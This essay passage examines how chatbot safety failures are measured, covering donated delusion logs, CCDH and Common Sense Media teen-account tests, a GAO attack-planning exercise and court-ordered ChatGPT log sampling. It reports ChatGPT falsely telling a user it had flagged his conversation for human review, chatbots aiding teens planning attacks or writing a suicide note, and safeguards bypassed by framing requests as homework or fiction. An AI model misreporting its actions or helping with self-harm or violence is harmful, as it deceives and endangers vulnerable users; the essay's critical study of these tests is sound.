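Unlike a screenshot, a donated transcript includes everything that happened before and after an alarming reply. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in May 2025, the chatbot had persuaded Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead who later called for regular reports, had Brooks's permission to analyse the logs.

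Some of the worst behaviour came after Brooks had stopped believing the delusion. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and when he doubted this, it claimed to have triggered a flag manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it said the conversation was marked for human review as a serious incident. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

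A grader who read only one of those replies and didn't know what ChatGPT can do might well have passed it as a responsible answer to an upset user. The full log showed how the claim developed under questioning, and the company's confirmation established that it was false. An analyst can use cases like this to write a grading rule ("the reply claims to have reported the conversation to staff") and apply it to a random sample.

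The case also shows how a company can miss the seriousness of a complaint. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, it told him about hallucinations and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. Yet when Adler applied OpenAI's own safety tools to the transcript, they repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages.

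*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study led by researchers at Stanford University, did this kind of work on a larger scale, labelling more than 390,000 messages from 19 donated logs. About one in five of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, and about one in six or seven of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The study does not establish whether such messages keep people talking or whether long conversations weaken the safeguards.

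The study drew only on cases of reported harm, so "one in five" isn't a rate for chatbots in general, or even for people with delusions. The sample leaves out people who came to no harm because their chatbot gently questioned the same beliefs early on. So few people donated logs that one very heavy user can also shift every percentage.

Recruiting donors at random would remove the first problem but not the second. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, 300 randomly chosen donors, the number *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited, would include an average of 0.2 such users. Researchers would need more than 4,000 donors to expect three. The people most in need of study might also be the least willing to share their chats.

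### Posing as users

Testers who pose as users can choose a situation, write the messages and count the bad replies, instead of waiting to come across a failure. This gives a failure rate conditional on conversations like the ones they wrote.

CCDH ran one such test with CNN and published it in March 2026. In November and December 2025, testers tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots, using accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. According to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*, the testers imitated teenagers with clear signs of mental distress and asked about past attacks, targets and weapons. Meta AI and Perplexity helped in all 18 scenarios. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

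Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* reports that, overall, the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence about 12% of the time. Claude was the exception, and consistently tried to steer the user away from harm. CCDH took this as proof that effective safeguards exist. The inference is sound, because one product handling the same messages well shows that the failures were avoidable.

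The 75% figure is harder to interpret. It gives ten products equal weight, although ChatGPT has vastly more users than Replika. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 responses in total, or about four per scenario for each chatbot. Replies within one scenario tend to resemble each other, so the evidence about any one chatbot is closer to 18 observations than to 70. Most importantly, the figure covers only conversations in which a troubled teenager asks for help with an attack, and the claim that "chatbots fail 75% of the time" leaves that out.

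The companies mostly replied that they had changed their products. Google and OpenAI said they were now using newer models, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot, and Meta mentioned a fix but didn't describe it. Outsiders can't tell from these replies whether the problem is gone. They can rerun the same prompts, which is a strong reason not to change the prompts between tests. But a company that has seen the prompts could fix those cases and little else.

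### "Safety Not Found" and its 82%

In November 2026 CCDH published *Safety Not Found*, a test of the teenage version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched in August. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”* describes the method. The researchers opened four accounts with a 13-year-old's date of birth, one each in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. They asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drug use. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable such behaviour, or presented the behaviour as positive or normal.

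About 41% of the replies were harmful by this standard, and 50% of those about eating disorders were. The figure rose to 82% when prompts used simple ways around the safeguards, such as saying the request was for homework. In one case, ChatGPT took 57 seconds to write a farewell note to a teenager's parents as a supposed fiction exercise.

The 82% can't be an average over equal numbers of plain and disguised questions. If plain questions failed 41% of the time, the disguised ones would have to fail 123% of the time. Either the figure covers mainly disguised questions, or it counts a question as failed if any version of it got a harmful reply. In the second case, the disguise worked on about 69% of the questions that ChatGPT had at first handled safely (41 of the remaining 59 points).

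Many of the replies that CCDH counted as harmful also contained warnings or crisis information. This strict standard is defensible because a warning doesn't remove the instructions next to it, but a grader who judged each reply as a whole might have reached a lower figure. CCDH also noted that follow-up questions usually led to firm refusals or to longer replies without harmful content, so a rate per conversation would differ from a rate per reply.

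OpenAI replied that it was studying the results but that they were hard to generalise from. It objected that the method wasn't applied consistently across AI products and didn't reflect typical real-world use. The second objection is right about prevalence. If one in 1,000 messages from teenagers resembled the plain questions, and ChatGPT treated them as it treated CCDH's, there would be 41 such failures per 100,000 messages. If one in 100 did, there would be 410. Only OpenAI can say which rate is closer to the real one, and its reply, as reported, doesn't include that information.

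The findings are still useful despite this objection. A parent whose child is thinking about suicide wants to know how ChatGPT responds to a child in that state, even if such conversations are rare. CCDH's position, quoted by Newsroom America, is that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." A conditional rate is the right measure for this purpose, provided that the test messages resemble what such children write. The 82% is also informative. A teenager who pretends that a request is homework is trying to get around the safeguards, so the conversation is adversarial. Harm generally matters less when the person harmed provoked it, but this case is an exception because the person at risk is a teenager.

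The tests are too different to compare the 41% with the result of CCDH's earlier test of ChatGPT, *Fake Friend*, which in August 2025 found that 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful. CommBox's *Fake friend* explains that the earlier replies came through the API, where researchers had sent the same prompts many times, while the new test used teenagers' accounts. Education Week (2025) reports that the earlier test used 20 prompts for each of three invented teenagers, so the 1,200 replies came from only 60 different prompts. Press reports also made one finding sound worse than it was. The chatbot suggested a follow-up in 47% of the harmful replies, and only some of those suggestions encouraged more of the same topic, but Education Week reported that all of them encouraged further harmful behaviour.

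### Better denominators, and tests that don't claim one

Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, tested the same teen version of ChatGPT and published its results in October 2026. One part of the test has an unusually clear denominator, the 201 messages that three child psychiatrists decided called for a crisis response. They chose these from 390 messages about mental health written by the group's staff. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the earlier version of ChatGPT gave a hotline number in reply to 33% of the 201 messages, and the teen version did so for 23%. The share of replies that mentioned a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%.

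Fixing the messages and the expert judgement before comparing the two versions makes this a fair test of change. With 201 messages, the ten-point fall in the share of replies with a hotline number has a margin of error of about nine points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain. The result applies only to messages that Common Sense Media wrote. A hotline number is also only one aspect of a reply, and clinical reviewers found much of the chatbot's crisis content "clinically sound", according to Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

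Results from newly created test accounts can mislead. In another part of the test, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which is Common Sense Media's own summary, reports that explicit discussion of these subjects brought no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. If so, the test measured the first hours of a new account rather than the protection most families have. Such a delay still matters, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the day of a crisis, but it is a different problem from alerts failing on established accounts. Repeating the test on accounts linked a week earlier would show whether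 the delay explains the missing alerts.

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get help with hypothetical attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused some requests at first, but within 12 hours of testing, each had supplied information that the GAO judged useful for planning. The GAO did not report percentages. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the GAO said the exercise was not statistically representative and warned against comparing the chatbots, because they were tested with different scenarios.

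The 12 hours matters more than any rate for judging the risk from a determined attacker. Anthropic objected that the GAO hadn't shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would help. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified that result. The test also understates what an attacker could do, because the investigators had adapted their requests to the older model and would presumably have adapted them again for the newer one.

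### Logs obtained through a court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. Its complaint included 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages almost word for word. In a court filing in February 2024, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had provoked these examples through tens of thousands of attempts, with prompts that often contained parts of the articles, and that normal people don't use ChatGPT in this way. The Times answered that it had simply been looking for evidence that its work had been copied.

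Both sides could be right, because the examples show what the model could do, not how often it did so for other users. The newspapers suing OpenAI asked for a random sample of real conversations to find out how often it happened.

The plaintiffs wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. The smaller sample is ample for estimating a rate. OpenAI later said that more than 99.99% of the 20 million had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant. With 2,000, the relative standard error of their share would be about 2%, and a sample six times as large would reduce it to about 1%. The larger sample would help mainly with measuring rarer events, such as ChatGPT reproducing text from one particular newspaper or article.

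The harder dispute was over who would search the sample. OpenAI proposed to run search terms itself and hand over only the conversations that matched, arguing that the rest were private conversations of people with no connection to the lawsuit. Removing names and account details doesn't fully protect their privacy, because people describe their illnesses, jobs and families in their messages. But if OpenAI had run the search, neither the newspapers nor anyone else outside the company could have estimated what share of the relevant conversations it missed. A paraphrased article, or a passage with a few words changed, might match no search term.

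In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She judged that removing these details, together with an existing order restricting who could see the material, was enough to protect users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

The sample is missing conversations that users deleted well before May 2025. OpenAI normally erases chats within about 30 days of a user deleting them, and a court did not order it to stop until that month. People who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall may have been more likely than others to delete their chats. Lawyers and experts can use the remaining conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for ordinary users. They could not use this access to publish a rate for delusions or bad crisis replies, because the court granted it for a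 copyright case.
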